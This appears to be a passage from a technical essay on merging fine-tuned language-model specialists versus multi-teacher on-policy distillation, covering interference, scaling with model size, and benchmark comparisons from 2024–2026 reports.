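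Finally, developers are training more specialists. DeepSeek used more than ten for DeepSeek-V4, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, although both developers combined them by distillation, which is covered below. Averaging twelve models would shrink each task vector to one-twelfth of its length. Adding all twelve vectors at full strength avoids this, but if they are equally long and perpendicular, the merged model ends up √12, or about 3.5, times as far from the base as any one specialist. The other eleven updates can then interfere with each skill. This problem would get worse as the number of specialists grew, even if none of them trained for longer.

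### Do larger models merge more easily?

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav, Vu and colleagues merged up to eight specialist models at sizes from 1 to 64 billion weights. Larger models merged more easily, and the choice of merging method mattered less for them. The specialists were fine-tuned on fixed datasets, so the study didn't cover long reinforcement learning.

More recent results for language models are consistent with this. When Ren and colleagues merged models with TIES, both GRPO and SFT specialists lost less of their skill as model size rose from 3 to 24 billion parameters.

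Lee and colleagues merged two pairs of Qwen2.5 specialists at more than one size. The table shows averages on their six benchmarks.

| Merge | Weights | Base | Merged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and Coder, instruction-tuned | 1.5 billion | 56.3 | 37.1 | −19.2 |
| Math and Coder, instruction-tuned | 7 billion | 68.0 | 56.0 | −12.0 |
| Instruct and Coder-Instruct | 3 billion | 60.7 | 61.5 | +0.8 |
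| Instruct and Coder-Instruct | 14 billion | 71.9 | 72.9 | +1.0 |

The Math and Coder merge did less damage in the larger model, which has 7 billion weights, but it was still destructive.

The other pair provides little evidence about size. Before averaging, Lee and colleagues shorten every task vector to the length of the shortest one. Ordinary instruction tuning changes Qwen2.5 far less than code training does, so this step probably removed nearly all of the Coder's update. This may also explain why adding the Instruct model to their merge of the Math and Coder base models at 7 billion weights raised the average from 49.5 to 68.6, slightly above the base.

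Ordinary post-training also seems to change larger models less, relative to the size of their weights. Wang measured average changes of 4.5 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.1 percent for the 3B model and 1.5 percent for the 7B. In the Llama family, the changes were 15.6 percent for the 1B model, 11.0 percent for the 3B and 4.5 percent for the 8B. But the 8B Llama model comes from a different release than the other two, and Wang cautions that training recipes varied. Developers also tend to use lower learning rates for larger models, which could produce the same trend.

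Theory gives some reason to expect model size to matter. Song and Zheng cite a proof that two-layer networks trained with SGD are very likely to be linearly mode connected if they are wide enough, once their neurons are matched. Transformers have many more layers, and the proof doesn't establish how wide a real model must be.

Wu and colleagues also found a shallower dip in instruction following at the larger of the two Qwen3 sizes they tested, but the larger model has a different architecture, which activates only some of its weights for each token.

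These results make it likely that larger model size helps, at least for merging specialists, but they don't show that it helps enough to offset the effect of longer training. Testing this would require training models of several sizes for several lengths of time and testing merges at each combination of size and training length.

### A conditional extrapolation

In Lee and colleagues' continued-pretraining experiment, the interference score for the Japanese and biomedical specialists grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens. If that trend held, a pair with a score at half the failure threshold would reach the threshold after about four times as many tokens in total. If the score grew linearly, it would take about twice as many.

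The pair's score was 0.699 × 10⁻³ after one billion tokens each, and the threshold was 1.9 × 10⁻³. The table extends both laws from that single point.

| Growth of the score | Half the threshold | The threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1.8 billion tokens | 7.4 billion tokens |
| Linear | 1.4 billion tokens | 2.7 billion tokens |

Lee and colleagues' own estimate of 7.5 billion is slightly different because they fitted a curve to eight checkpoints.

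If compute grew 4.5-fold a year and developers spent all of the increase on more tokens for a model of the same size, a pair at half the threshold would reach it in about 11 months under the square-root law and five or six months under the linear one. These assumptions are unrealistic because developers also spend compute on larger models and longer answers.

The calculation doesn't apply to linear interpolation between a base and an aligned model, because the interference score is always zero for a single task vector. The threshold is also an absolute amount of weight change, and every destructive merge supporting it used Qwen2.5 models, so a family with larger or smaller weights could have a different limit.

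Token count is a poor measure of training length in reinforcement learning. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 7.5 billion tokens would take about 28,600 steps of 262,144 tokens each. A reinforcement learning run with 512 answers per step, each a million tokens long, would reach 7.5 billion tokens in 15 steps.

The steps are usually much shorter too. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ in the first stage of training, while many reinforcement learning runs use about 10⁻⁶. If the steps point in unrelated directions, a run at the lower rate needs 10,000 times as many steps to move the weights equally far. A developer can avoid these conversions by measuring how far the weights have moved at each checkpoint.

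### Which developers average weights?

Several developers have averaged weights in released models. Wu and colleagues note that Moonshot AI, when building Kimi k1.5 (2025), averaged a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly, which amounts to α = 0.5. Cohere merged separately trained domain experts while making Command A (2025), and Lee and colleagues cite Cohere's work as an example of merging in production.

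Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (2025), with 3 billion parameters, comes closest to interpolating between a base and an aligned model. Its developers averaged several preference-trained checkpoints, then mixed the result, weighted 0.9, with a checkpoint from before alignment, weighted 0.1. They did this to recover performance on long texts, which later training had damaged. The mix at α = 0.9 was useful, but the model is small and the result doesn't show how mixes near the middle of the line perform.

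Many of the larger models from 2026 instead use multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers train specialists separately and then train a single student to imitate them. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that subject computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. For the token the student wrote, the training signal is

ln(specialist's probability) − ln(student's probability)

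If the student gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the signal is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the signal is about −1.4 and training makes it less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, while a pass-or-fail reward gives one result for the whole answer.

### Did merging fail for the developers who distil?

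Some developers do cite the weaknesses of merging as a reason to use distillation instead. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026) states that merging often sacrifices some skills for others, while distillation keeps the best teacher's performance in every domain. Its results don't fully support the claim about distillation. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the student's score rose from 42.5 before distillation to 45.4 after, only about a third of the way to the teacher's 51.7.

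*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) likewise says that distillation avoids the performance loss often seen with weight merging and with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, but it gives no measurements at that point to support either claim. The remark therefore doesn't show how badly a merge of DeepSeek-V4's own specialists would have performed.

Other reports explain the choice differently. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* contrasts distillation with fine-tuning the student on teacher-written text, which doesn't prepare the student for the consequences of its own mistakes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining an expert in reasoning and tool use with one in helpfulness and safety, and says that distillation let the developers train and test each separately. Merging would also let them do this.

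*Motif 3* (2026) describes distilling seven specialists. Lambert lists Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use the method, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. A developer might choose distillation without having tried a merge, so its use alone is not evidence that merging failed.

Ma, Wei and colleagues at Xiaomi published a direct comparison in *MOPD* (2026). They fine-tuned the Qwen3-30B-A3B base, trained three specialists from the result with reinforcement learning, and combined the specialists in several ways. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement over the fine-tuned model remained after combining.

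| Method | Mathematics | Instruction-following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on all tasks | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Plain averaging seems to have diluted the specialists' improvements, though Ma and colleagues describe it as a broad failure. Averaging three specialists scales each task vector to a third of its strength, and the merged model kept a third of the improvement. If a barrier had caused the loss, the merged model should have kept less than a third, and perhaps done worse than the model it started from. Task arithmetic, which can use larger coefficients, recovered most of what averaging lost.

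Distillation's lead over task arithmetic is also smaller than the percentages suggest. The specialists improved mathematics by only about nine points, so small differences in score become large percentages of that improvement. Across the five benchmarks, distillation averaged a raw score of 67.8 and task arithmetic averaged 67.2. On the two mathematics competitions, which have 60 problems in total, the difference is about one problem. Distillation's more practical advantage is that its results were more even across subjects. Task arithmetic also depends on finding good coefficients.

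Distillation doesn't remove the need for a shared starting point either. Ma and colleagues found that distillation was much more stable when the student and its teachers came from the same fine-tuned checkpoint.

### Can merging match distillation?

Some recent work suggests that better merging can replace most of the training that distillation requires. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats each layer separately and looks for the merged weights whose outputs are closest to each specialist's on that specialist's own inputs. For a linear layer, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution.

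With a single weight and two specialists, the solution is

w = (C₁w₁ + C₂w₂) / (C₁ + C₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the specialists' values and C₁ and C₂ are the average squared inputs that reach the weight in each specialist's work. Suppose the values are 0.5 and 0.3, with C₁ = 9 and C₂ = 1. The plain average is 0.4, which gives a total squared output error of 9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.1² = 0.10. The least-squares value is 0.48, and its error is 9 × 0.02² + 1 × 0.18² = 0.036. The specialist that relies more on the weight gets more say in its value. If both relied on it equally, the method would give the plain average and the conflict would remain.

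Estimating these quantities took only a few hundred of each specialist's own answers. The merged model nearly matched each of its two specialists and was more accurate than either on average. However, the method works only if the specialists share the same base, so it can't combine models of different sizes.

*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by approximating the distillation loss with a parabola. Under this approximation, the best student is a merge that weights each specialist's parameters by how strongly they affect its answers. A merge based on this idea beat a distilled student in one test setting and came close to the best trained model in another.

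Developers can also combine merging with distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) first merges five vision-language specialists and then distils them into the merged model. *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an equal merge of five specialists and, during distillation, adds more of the task vector for any subject where the student lags. This recovered more of the specialists' skills than distilling from a fixed equal merge. No weighted average of the specialists could produce some of its strong merges, because the overall size of the update mattered as well as the balance between specialists.

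The parabola approximation is accurate when the specialists are close together and should get worse as they move apart, which would widen distillation's lead over merging. Repeating Ma and colleagues' comparison with specialists trained for 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 steps, with new merging coefficients each time, would test whether longer training tightens the limits in this way.
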